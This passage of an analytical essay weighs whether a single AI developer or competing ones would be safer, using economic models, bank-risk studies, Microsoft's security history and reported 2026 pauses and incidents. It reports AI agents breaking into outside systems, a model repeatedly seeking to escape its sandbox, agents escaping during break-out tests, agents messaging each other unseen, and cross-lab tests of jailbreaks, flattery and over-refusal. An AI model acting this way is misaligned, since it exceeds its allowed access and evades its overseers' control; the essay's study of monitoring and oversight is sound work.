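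Tsoy finds that competition usually makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. Suppose four agencies offer moderately similar services, rated 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). By Tsoy's formulas, half of what one agency gains by reducing its accident costs comes at the expense of the other three. If the four coordinated their spending, they would not count that half as a gain, so they would invest less in safety.

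The developer may spend too little because it has to bargain with the agencies over its fees. Suppose it could spend $10 million on training that would save the agencies $16 million. If it had half the bargaining power, its fees might rise by only $8 million, so it would not do the training. Tsoy suggests that government subsidies or a minimum safety standard could help. A very strict standard might drive the developer out of the market.

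More competition among the agencies does not always make the product safer. It lowers their profits, leaving them less reason and less money to invest, so the total amount of safety training can fall. But having more agencies encourages the developer to invest more, because the same training then benefits more customers.

Tsoy finds that a single developer may underinvest in safety, and a frontier monopolist would be in that position. But Tsoy argues in an appendix that adding more developers should not change the result much, because competition would lower the fees agencies pay without giving any developer a larger share of the benefits from safety. On this view, competition among agencies matters more than competition among developers. However, the model leaves out catastrophic risks and races between developers. It applies to bad advice and toxic language, not to an AI that escapes its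 developer's control.

Yongmin Chen and Xinyu Hua (2017) examine reputation more closely in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*. A company can save money by cutting safety, but it will lose future sales if customers find out. A good reputation brings in less money when competitors offer very similar products, because prices are lower. Chen and Hua conclude that in that case the law should make companies pay more of the cost of accidents.

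Adding companies has a less predictable effect. Each sells less, so it gains less from a good reputation, but it also saves less by cutting safety. The best level of legal liability may therefore rise or fall as the number of companies grows. Chen and Hua give some support to the idea that profitable companies have more to lose, which economists have studied most thoroughly in banking.

### Banks with something to lose

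Banks are strongly tempted to gamble because their owners keep the profit if a risky investment succeeds, while deposit insurance pays much of the loss if it fails badly enough to close the bank. Insured depositors have little reason to ask what the bank is doing with their money.

Michael Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that protection from competition had restrained this temptation in the United States. Regulations had made it hard to open a rival bank, so a charter, or permission to run a bank, was worth a lot of money. A bank that failed lost its charter, so bankers had less to lose as new competitors entered and charters fell in value.

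For example, suppose a gamble is equally likely to earn a bank's owners $50 million or to close the bank. If the charter is worth $20 million, the expected gain is $25 million and the expected loss is $10 million, so the owners gamble. If the charter is worth $100 million, the expected loss is $50 million, so they don't.

Keeley tested this with data on large American bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He judged their market power by comparing the market value of their assets with the value in their accounts. Banks with more market power held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid less interest on deposits above the insurance limit, which suggests that depositors with money at risk thought these banks were safer. But his measure is imperfect, because investors also value a bank highly if it has good managers.

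Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin's *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (2017) used a stronger design. US states had opened to out-of-state banks at different times, and banks near a newly opened border faced more new competition than distant ones. The paper found that stronger competition reduced banks' profits and increased their risk. This supports Keeley, though the paper studied degrees of competition rather than monopoly.

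John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló (2005) argued the opposite in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*. They pointed out that borrowers also choose how much risk to take. A bank with few competitors can charge high interest, and a business paying it may need to take bigger risks.

Suppose a business borrows $100 for a year. It can choose a safe project that returns $115, or a risky one with an equal chance of returning $120 or nothing. At 5 percent interest, it expects to make $10 from the safe project and $7.50 from the risky one, since it repays nothing if the project fails. At 12 percent, it expects $3 from the safe project and $4 from the risky one. The higher rate leads the business to choose the risky project, which leaves the bank with more bad loans.

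*Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* by David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo (2010) combines the two arguments. In their model, borrowers do not all fail at once, so interest from the successful ones helps cover losses on the others. For example, if a bank makes 100 loans of $100 and four borrowers repay nothing, it loses $400. At 10 percent interest, the other 96 pay $960 in interest. At 4 percent they pay only $384, which does not cover the loss.

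New competitors lower the interest rates that banks charge on loans. This makes banks safer by encouraging borrowers to choose safer projects, but also weaker by reducing the interest they collect. Martinez-Miera and Repullo found that the first effect can dominate when there are few banks, and the second dominates when there are many. The risk of failure can therefore be lowest at some number in between, so Keeley may be right about a crowded market but not about a monopoly. This result comes from theory, not data, and AI has no obvious equivalent of the interest rate that pushes borrowers to take risks.

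By Keeley's reasoning, an AI monopolist might be careful about some dangers, because it would lose a very valuable business if the government closed it after a serious accident. But the threat of closure might not be credible if the army, hospitals and tax office all depended on its systems. Governments have often rescued large banks because they feared the effects of letting them fail, and a sole AI supplier could expect similar treatment.

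Even a credible threat of closure would make the company consider only its own losses. If its business were worth $1 trillion and an accident could do $20 trillion of damage, it would consider at most one-twentieth of the harm. In a catastrophe that killed everyone, the owners would die too, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful. But their deaths would be a small part of the total loss, and they might accept a risk to everyone's lives that most people would refuse.

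A monopolist could also profit from some of the harm that critics fear. If it used its systems to gain power over a government, for example through a coup, it would gain market power and its charter would become more valuable, whereas a bank loses its market power when it fails.

### Microsoft stops work on Windows

Microsoft's history gives some idea of how a dominant software company uses its slack over many years. In 1999 a federal judge found that it had a monopoly in personal computer operating systems, and in 2001 an appeals court agreed. In January 2002 Bill Gates, its chairman, told employees to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. The company then paused Windows development so its engineers could look for security flaws.

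In an email to customers that July, Gates wrote that the halt had interrupted the work of more than 8,500 engineers. Microsoft had planned for 30 days, but the halt lasted nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million. It is probably the best commercial example of the argument from slack, because few companies could have afforded it and Microsoft had little reason to fear that customers would abandon Windows while they waited.

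But Microsoft already had a near-monopoly when it built the flaws into its software. It halted development only after customers had suffered serious attacks, including the Code Red and Nimda worms of 2001. Those worms attacked its web server, which faced strong competition from the free program Apache. In September 2001 the research company Gartner advised businesses hit by both worms to look for alternatives. Competition in a neighboring market may therefore have helped persuade Microsoft to use its slack in Windows to improve security.

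Microsoft did not find every flaw during the halt. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through one that was still present in Windows Server 2003, the first major version released after the review. But by Microsoft's own later count, that version had fewer serious security bulletins than Windows 2000 over a comparable period. The company also made security reviews a regular part of its development process.

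Two decades later, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, thought the company had lost its focus on security. In 2023 hackers linked to China had used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge login credentials and steal email from 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The board published its report on the theft in April 2024.

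The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its "security culture was inadequate and requires an overhaul." Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the process caused a major outage, and had not finished a system to do it automatically. The board found that other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft, using detailed activity records for which it paid extra.

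Microsoft had also published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key, and did not correct it for months after realizing that the company had no evidence for part of it. The board recommended that Microsoft consider delaying new features in its cloud products until it had made substantial security improvements, much as Gates had done with Windows.

By then Microsoft was competing with Amazon and Google in cloud computing, so monopoly alone does not explain its failures. Rushing to keep up with those rivals may have contributed. But many government agencies depended on its email and office software and could not easily leave, which weakened the penalty for poor security. In May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to put security ahead of new features, 22 years after Gates had given the same instruction.

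## Have competing laboratories been able to pause?

Microsoft could stop work on Windows for nearly two months because few of its customers had an alternative. According to the argument from slack, an AI developer with close rivals should find pausing much harder. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed parts of their work several times in 2026. But companies have also lowered their standards when a rival moved ahead, and Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest example.

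### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google could have released a chatbot well before OpenAI did. Its researchers described one called Meena in January 2020, and the company demonstrated a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. Two of the engineers behind these systems, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted Google to release them to the public. Managers refused, partly because they thought the chatbot fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left in 2021 to start their own company.

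OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. At a staff meeting that December, according to CNBC, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said that Google had to move more conservatively than a startup because wrong answers could damage its reputation more. Google soon became less cautious. In *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* (2023), the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. The company also planned to speed up its fairness and ethics reviews. It released its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

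Bloomberg reported in *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) that one employee had called Bard "a pathological liar" and that a manager had overruled a review that found the chatbot was not ready. The manager replied that she had passed the reviewers' concerns to senior leaders, who then chose a limited, experimental launch.

Google's change of course is good evidence that a rival can change within weeks how much risk a company considers acceptable, but weaker evidence that Google had waited for the sake of safety. The company earned most of its money from advertisements next to search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for them, so Arrow's replacement effect would have given Google a reason to delay even if it had cared nothing about safety. The years of waiting also had not produced a reliable product. An advertisement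 for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and the value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Rivalry has also changed what developers promise. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. OpenAI may now adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

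The clause makes some sense, because refusing to help with a cyberattack protects few people if anyone can already get the same help from a rival's model. But it also lets the least careful developer lower the standards of a more careful one, and OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold.

Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the same framework also committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model that reached the "Critical" level of danger, so that staff could work out further protections. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

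Anthropic has weakened its promises more than once. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it promised to define the next level of danger and its warning signs before reaching the current one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level's protections without fully defining the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

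Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its new policy applies the argument from slack. Anthropic would no longer pause if it also lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

According to a summary from Fudan University, a laboratory used similar reasoning in its report on pauses, preferring a verified halt by leading laboratories in several countries to stopping alone.

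These documents are good evidence of what the companies wanted to be free to do but weaker evidence of what they did next, since Anthropic delayed its next model nine months after dropping the promise.

### Eight halts and delays

Half of the episodes below stopped some kind of training or internal work. The others only kept a model from the public.

| Developer and start | What stopped | How long | What continued | Stated reason | Known cost |
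|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Release of an open-weight model | About three weeks | Work on GPT-5 | More safety tests | A Chinese rival released its model first |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | General release of Mythos | About four months | Sale of other models | Too powerful for immediate release | Much of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks; until August 28 for the largest run | Smaller training runs, other research, products | Hugging Face incident and better hacking abilities | An estimated $4–15 million in computing to investigate, plus delays |
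| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Riskier training environments and outside hacking tests | Several weeks | Other training | Security, after its models broke into outside systems | Unknown |
| OpenAI, September 20, 2026 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its best models | 11 days | Work with weaker models | A model had reached the internet | Unknown |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; a successor was out by late November | Sale of earlier models | Unauthorized behavior | Unknown |
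| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | General release of some advanced models | Until it can detect misuse better | Sale of existing models | The models fell short of its standards | "Costly delays" |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects, other releases | A higher standard, with no incident | Lost time, only partly recovered |

OpenAI's July halt was the broadest. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems. Staff then examined each kind of work separately to decide whether it could safely resume. The company said meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." Its expanded monitoring also takes extra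 computing power, equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use to run.

Pausing has since become part of normal procedure. If a monitor reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the run. A developer can make many such pauses and still compete, even in a close race.

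Restricting one model may slow a company very little. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model, and limited where staff could run it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the work OpenAI analyzed, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent.

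Moving researchers to weaker models may well have reduced the danger, as intended. But the researchers were still improving AI, and some of what they learned could presumably help the next Astra. The July halt had a stronger effect, because computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their systems. By September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had announced that the largest run had restarted and that Astra would be available soon, although some small experimental runs were still on hold.

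The September halt was shorter but closer to a complete stop. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, and some agents escaped and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed on October 1.

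Two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Delaying a release differs from delaying training because the company gives up sales but its researchers can still use the finished model, including to build the next one. Amodei said in October that holding back Mythos had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. That is a large loss if he is right, and outsiders cannot easily check his estimate. But the delay did not necessarily slow Anthropic's own research.

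ChinaTalk makes the same distinction and does not count delayed releases as pacing. Withholding a model may slow Chinese developers who would have learned from it, but American rivals with their own advanced methods have less need to copy it, so a company that delays a release can still lose customers to them.

Companies have sometimes restricted their own use of a model too. In July 2026 OpenAI paused internal access to a model built to work for long periods. Earlier models had stopped at the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they run, but this one often kept looking for a way out. Anthropic limited internal use of one model while it finished testing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

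### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay of its next model is the most interesting case because Amodei says no incident or suspected incident caused it. The company moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Amodei says he will extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by then.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If the transferred engineers would otherwise have been training models, the delay will set Anthropic back more than idle computers alone would.

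Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* describes a footnote in which Amodei says that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale work, which will recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. The real delay to Anthropic's progress is therefore shorter than six weeks.

Before it slowed down, the company was also developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to METR's estimate from the company's internal data, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). At that speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks a year would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as the year before.

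The blogger at Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can know whether the delay happened, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin. A reader of StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspects that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway.

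In the prospectus it filed on October 26, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so even the Tech Trenches blogger believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. The delay was probably real, but the filing doesn't prove that Anthropic gave up six weeks it would otherwise have used for pretraining.

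ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, first sold to the public on November 19, rose by 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's announcement. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy.

### What rivals did in the meantime

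OpenAI stopped its most advanced training on September 20 without an agreement that its competitors would pause too. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days later, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, initially with restricted access, on September 30. OpenAI resumed training the next day.

Google kept releasing models through the autumn. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. The last, Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Google. In September, Google had disclosed an incident of its own, in which Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Two companies can therefore have somewhat similar incidents and respond at very different speeds.

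The companies that paused kept selling new models. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, the month it had planned to start training their successor. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorized behavior but had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by Thanksgiving, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

OpenAI's delay of its open-weight model in 2025 followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch* reports that Altman postponed the model indefinitely because a company cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. The Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the same day, but OpenAI still waited until August to release its own.

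In each of these cases, a company with close rivals stopped something, usually while the rivals kept going, so companies can be able to stop even when they face competition. It is harder to tell whether competition keeps the pauses too short.

### How long a rival can wait

Six weeks is a large part of an American developer's usual lead. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose almost half its lead if it made no progress for that long. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

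Amodei thinks safety work could use an extra year or two. Anthropic would need about nine six-week delays to gain one year and 17 to gain two, without losing so much money or staff that it could no longer compete. Neither company has done anything close to this so far.

Another reader of StanislavKrym's post suggests why a company worried about AI might still refuse to pause for long. Suppose Anthropic believes AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first, and a 60 percent chance if someone else does. By that estimate, pausing while others continued would make a bad outcome more likely.

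The same reasoning allows a short pause. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70 percent. A delay that cut its chance of being first to 45 percent would still be worthwhile if it raised the chance that Anthropic's own AI turned out well from 80 percent to a little over 82. But if a longer pause cut its chance of being first below 25 percent, the overall chance would fall below 70 percent even if Anthropic's AI were certain to turn out well.

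A developer with no rivals would not face this limit. Neither would one that trusted its rivals as much as itself, since it would not matter for safety who finished first. The limit therefore depends on the number of developers and on distrust between them, which plays a role similar to enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The limit is also easy to abuse, because nearly every company believes it is more responsible than its competitors.

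### Caution or repair

OpenAI's halts in July and September came after its models had escaped from its research systems. A monopolist would also have had to repair those systems, and would have risked lawsuits and public anger if it had carried on. The halts show that a competing developer can stop for an emergency, but not that it will give up time when it could continue safely or without attracting attention.

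The halts that went beyond fixing the immediate problem are better evidence that competing laboratories have room for extra caution. OpenAI held back its largest run for several weeks after other training had resumed, and Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for about four months. Anthropic's November delay is weaker evidence because it was partly meant to prevent the theft of model weights, and even a company with no interest in public safety would want to protect its most valuable property.

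A monopolist could have waited much longer in all of these cases. Without competition from Gemini or Claude, OpenAI might have paused its largest run for six months while it studied why its agents had attacked other companies. But it might instead have fixed the leak and carried on, because customers would have had no alternative and no competitor with a better record to compare it with.

Rivalry can also reward caution. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which companies copy one another's good practices to attract staff. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety policies, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies often become more interested in the policy. A monopolist would not face this pressure, since recruits would have no other developer to join.

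Mowshowitz doubts that this helps enough. Candidates may praise a safety policy because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, and a company that races to attract people and influence its rivals also pushes those rivals to build superintelligence sooner. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how it would notice this or why it would then stop. A monopolist would also have to judge when to stop, with fewer rivals to correct it.

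The length of future halts could help distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a developer finds two equally serious faults, one when it is eight months ahead of its nearest rival and one when it is a month ahead. If it stops for 12 weeks the first time and two weeks the second, competition is probably shortening its halts. If it stops for five weeks both times, the length probably depends on how long the repair takes. A few cases would not be enough, because no two faults are quite alike and companies often hide their best models, so their true lead is hard to measure.

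Pauses would be easier to judge if developers published their conditions for resuming work before each halt and let outside evaluators record whether they had met them. Anthropic will have to decide in January whether to resume. If its security or alignment work is unfinished and it keeps waiting while Google moves ahead, it will have shown that a developer can put safety first even when that means losing ground to a competitor. If it begins training with the work unfinished, the argument from slack will look stronger. If it finishes the work on time, the restart will be little evidence either way.

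None of this would show what a monopolist would do. To learn that, someone would have to observe a developer with no close rival after it discovered a serious fault that the public didn't know about. If it stopped for longer than competing developers do over similar faults, slack would explain the longer pause. If it hid the fault and continued, competition and outside scrutiny probably explain much of the caution that OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2026. No frontier AI developer has been in that position, but the Soviet nuclear program was for decades.

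## Who would find a single developer's faults

A monopolist could hide a serious fault only until someone else found it. Writers on safety use the term "cross-check" for an examination of a developer by someone it does not control. Rivals and outside testers can cross-check a developer's models, though they usually have no legal power over the company. Regulators often know less about the technology, but they can demand documents, set standards and impose penalties. A merger would remove the rivals and leave testers and regulators with no other company to compare the monopolist with.

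### Two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on August 27. Each company relaxed some of the usual filters around its own models so that the tests would measure the models themselves. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with the same tests run on the two Claude models for comparison.

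Bowman and colleagues relied mainly on an AI agent, built on Claude, that played a user and invented difficult situations. Their scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude also did the scoring, nearly always without being told which model had produced the answers.

They found no model that was egregiously misaligned. On most of the tests, OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's best models, though it refused harmless requests somewhat more often. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users plan crimes, often after one direct request. Most models from both companies flattered users too much, and some eventually encouraged users who seemed delusional.

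OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at keeping to their original instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more questions but also made up more facts.

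Both companies published faults in a competitor's products and admitted that the competitor did better on some tests. Anthropic's praise for o3 is especially believable because Anthropic had a commercial reason to withhold it.

The exchange had serious limits. All the models were already on sale, so the tests could not prevent a dangerous release. Bowman and colleagues could not use tests that require access to a model's private reasoning. They also ran OpenAI's models in an unfamiliar format, which probably explains why GPT-4o and o3 made errors with their tools in about 6 percent of conversations. The companies showed each other their results before publication, which helped them avoid misunderstandings but gave each a chance to ask for gentler wording. Either company could have refused to take part.

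Bowman and his colleagues expect such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organizing. They think developers could achieve more by publishing their tests. Outsiders could run published tests on a monopolist's models too, so a merger would not end this kind of checking. But someone has to keep inventing new tests, and Bowman and his colleagues write that "no single research team can explore the full space" of useful ideas. OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests of situations that OpenAI had not prioritized. A merger would leave fewer independent teams to invent new tests.

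### Who discovered the break-ins of 2026

Real accidents are a harder test of outside checking than a planned exchange. In 2026, models from four developers entered computer systems without permission, mostly during tests of their hacking abilities. The table also includes two groups of milder incidents. In one, OpenAI's agents left messages on public websites, and in the other, agents looked for weaknesses but there was no sign that they got in.

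| Incident | Who first noticed | Who first made it public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face, July | The victim | The victim, July 16; OpenAI named its models on July 21 |
| Claude models enter three organizations, from April | Anthropic, July 24, after a rival's disclosure | Anthropic, July 30 |
| A Claude model enters an outside machine, January | Anthropic, August, while preparing records for an outside evaluator | Anthropic |
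| A Meta model enters another company's systems | Unclear | The press; Meta confirmed it in August |
| Gemini enters three companies, May | Unclear | Google, September |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, June 18 | OpenAI, August 11 | The Australian government, September 24 |
| OpenAI's agents leave messages on ten websites | Independent investigators | The press |
| Agents probe three public data sites, May and June | An independent laboratory | The same laboratory |

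Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected the intrusion into its own systems and announced it in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before anyone there knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI had already seen parts of the problem. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff also investigated an alert on June 27 and decided that the evaluation could continue.

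In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives a less flattering account, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had obtained. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them because of the attack, and OpenAI realized only then that its own models were responsible. Both accounts may be true, since OpenAI could have found the activity on its own network and then learned from Hugging Face that it was connected to the attack.

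A rival's disclosure had its clearest effect at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began to review 141,006 of its own test runs two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official quoted in Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, said that Anthropic found the break-ins "because they started looking for them."

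This is weaker evidence for competition than it seems. OpenAI also searched its own records after the Hugging Face incident and found the Medicare break-in. A monopolist that had caused the same accident would have had the same reason to look for others. Competition did let Anthropic learn from another developer's accident, whereas a monopolist could learn only from its own.

Competition may also make disclosure more attractive. Anthropic listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real, and encouraged other developers to conduct similar reviews. Meta and Google acknowledged their incidents in the following weeks, but Meta did so only after a news site, The Information, had reported its case, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

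Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have noticed the Medicare break-in before OpenAI reported it. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent entered a portal for health statistics after the site had refused some of its requests. OpenAI found the incident in August and emailed a public mailbox on September 10. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about both the delay and the use of that mailbox. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A monopolist could have waited just as long to report the incident, or not reported it at all.

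Independent researchers found some of the milder incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, citing Reuters, reports that six investigators traced OpenAI's agents to ten more websites, where the agents had left one another messages. The laboratory Transluce found agents probing an Australian health institute and two American sites for weaknesses. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* reports that Transluce saw no evidence that the probes had succeeded, and that it tied only two of the three directly to agents attributed to OpenAI. These researchers could have done the same work on a monopolist's agents, because the evidence was on public websites.

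No competing developer is known to have discovered any of the incidents in the table, but a competitor's model did help one victim, Hugging Face, investigate an attack. Hugging Face first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours work that usually takes days. If OpenAI had been the only developer of advanced models, Hugging Face might have had to ask the company responsible for the attack to help investigate it.

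### More developers, more accidents

More scrutiny might not make up for the extra accidents that extra developers cause. If five developers each caused ten break-ins a year, and outsiders and rivals caught 60 percent of them, twenty would go unnoticed. If a lone developer also caused ten and outsiders caught only 30 percent, seven would go unnoticed. The public would be safer with the lone developer, even though a smaller share of its break-ins would be caught.

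But the comparison depends on the monopolist doing only a fifth as much testing as the five companies combined. In Anthropic's first review, six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 43 break-ins, whether one company or five did them. If a monopolist did all the testing the five did, it would cause 50 break-ins, and outsiders would miss 35 of them.

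OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). By then OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organizations about its models' behavior, according to Tom's Guide. California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). These figures are hard to interpret because they count very different things, from spam on a wiki to a serious intrusion, and California's is an allegation that a court has yet to test. Still, one company can clearly produce a great many incidents on its own.

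### Could outside evaluators replace rivals?

Independent evaluators could preserve much of this checking. Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it was gathering records to send to METR. Its own search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has also reported alarming behavior, according to ITPro. METR and the institute don't compete with the developers, and both could continue after a merger.

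An evaluator that works by invitation sees only what the developer agrees to show it. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face incident, but only the events of July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates cover the attack but not the first messages between agents in May or the agents' entry into OpenAI's own research cluster on July 19, both of which OpenAI describes in its account.

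A merger would make evaluators more dependent on the developer. Today, an evaluator that refuses one company's terms can still work with the others, and people will ask why one company gives it less access than its competitors. After a merger, an evaluator that offended the monopolist would have no other frontier models to study. With only one company to examine, evaluators would also lose their sense of what security is normal and find it harder to recognize unusual carelessness.

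A monopolist might be easier to examine in one respect. OpenAI and Anthropic still restrict their embedded evaluators, partly to protect trade secrets. A developer with no competitors would have fewer trade secrets to protect, although foreign governments would still want its model weights. It could therefore let evaluators see more, but it might not unless something compelled it to.

A law could compel the developer to admit evaluators, let a government agency choose them, and pay them from a tax on the developer so that the developer could not cut their income. These evaluators would probably be more independent of a monopolist than today's evaluators are of OpenAI. But they would depend on the agency, and the government might own the developer or rely on it for national defense.

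Evaluators can also cause accidents. In the first three Anthropic incidents, Anthropic and the testing firm Irregular had misunderstood each other about whether the test machines could reach the internet. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given Meta's model internet access too. When several developers hire the same testing firm, its mistakes can affect all of them. A monopolist that relied on one evaluator would also be exposed to that evaluator's mistakes, and there would be no competitor using another firm whose results might reveal them.

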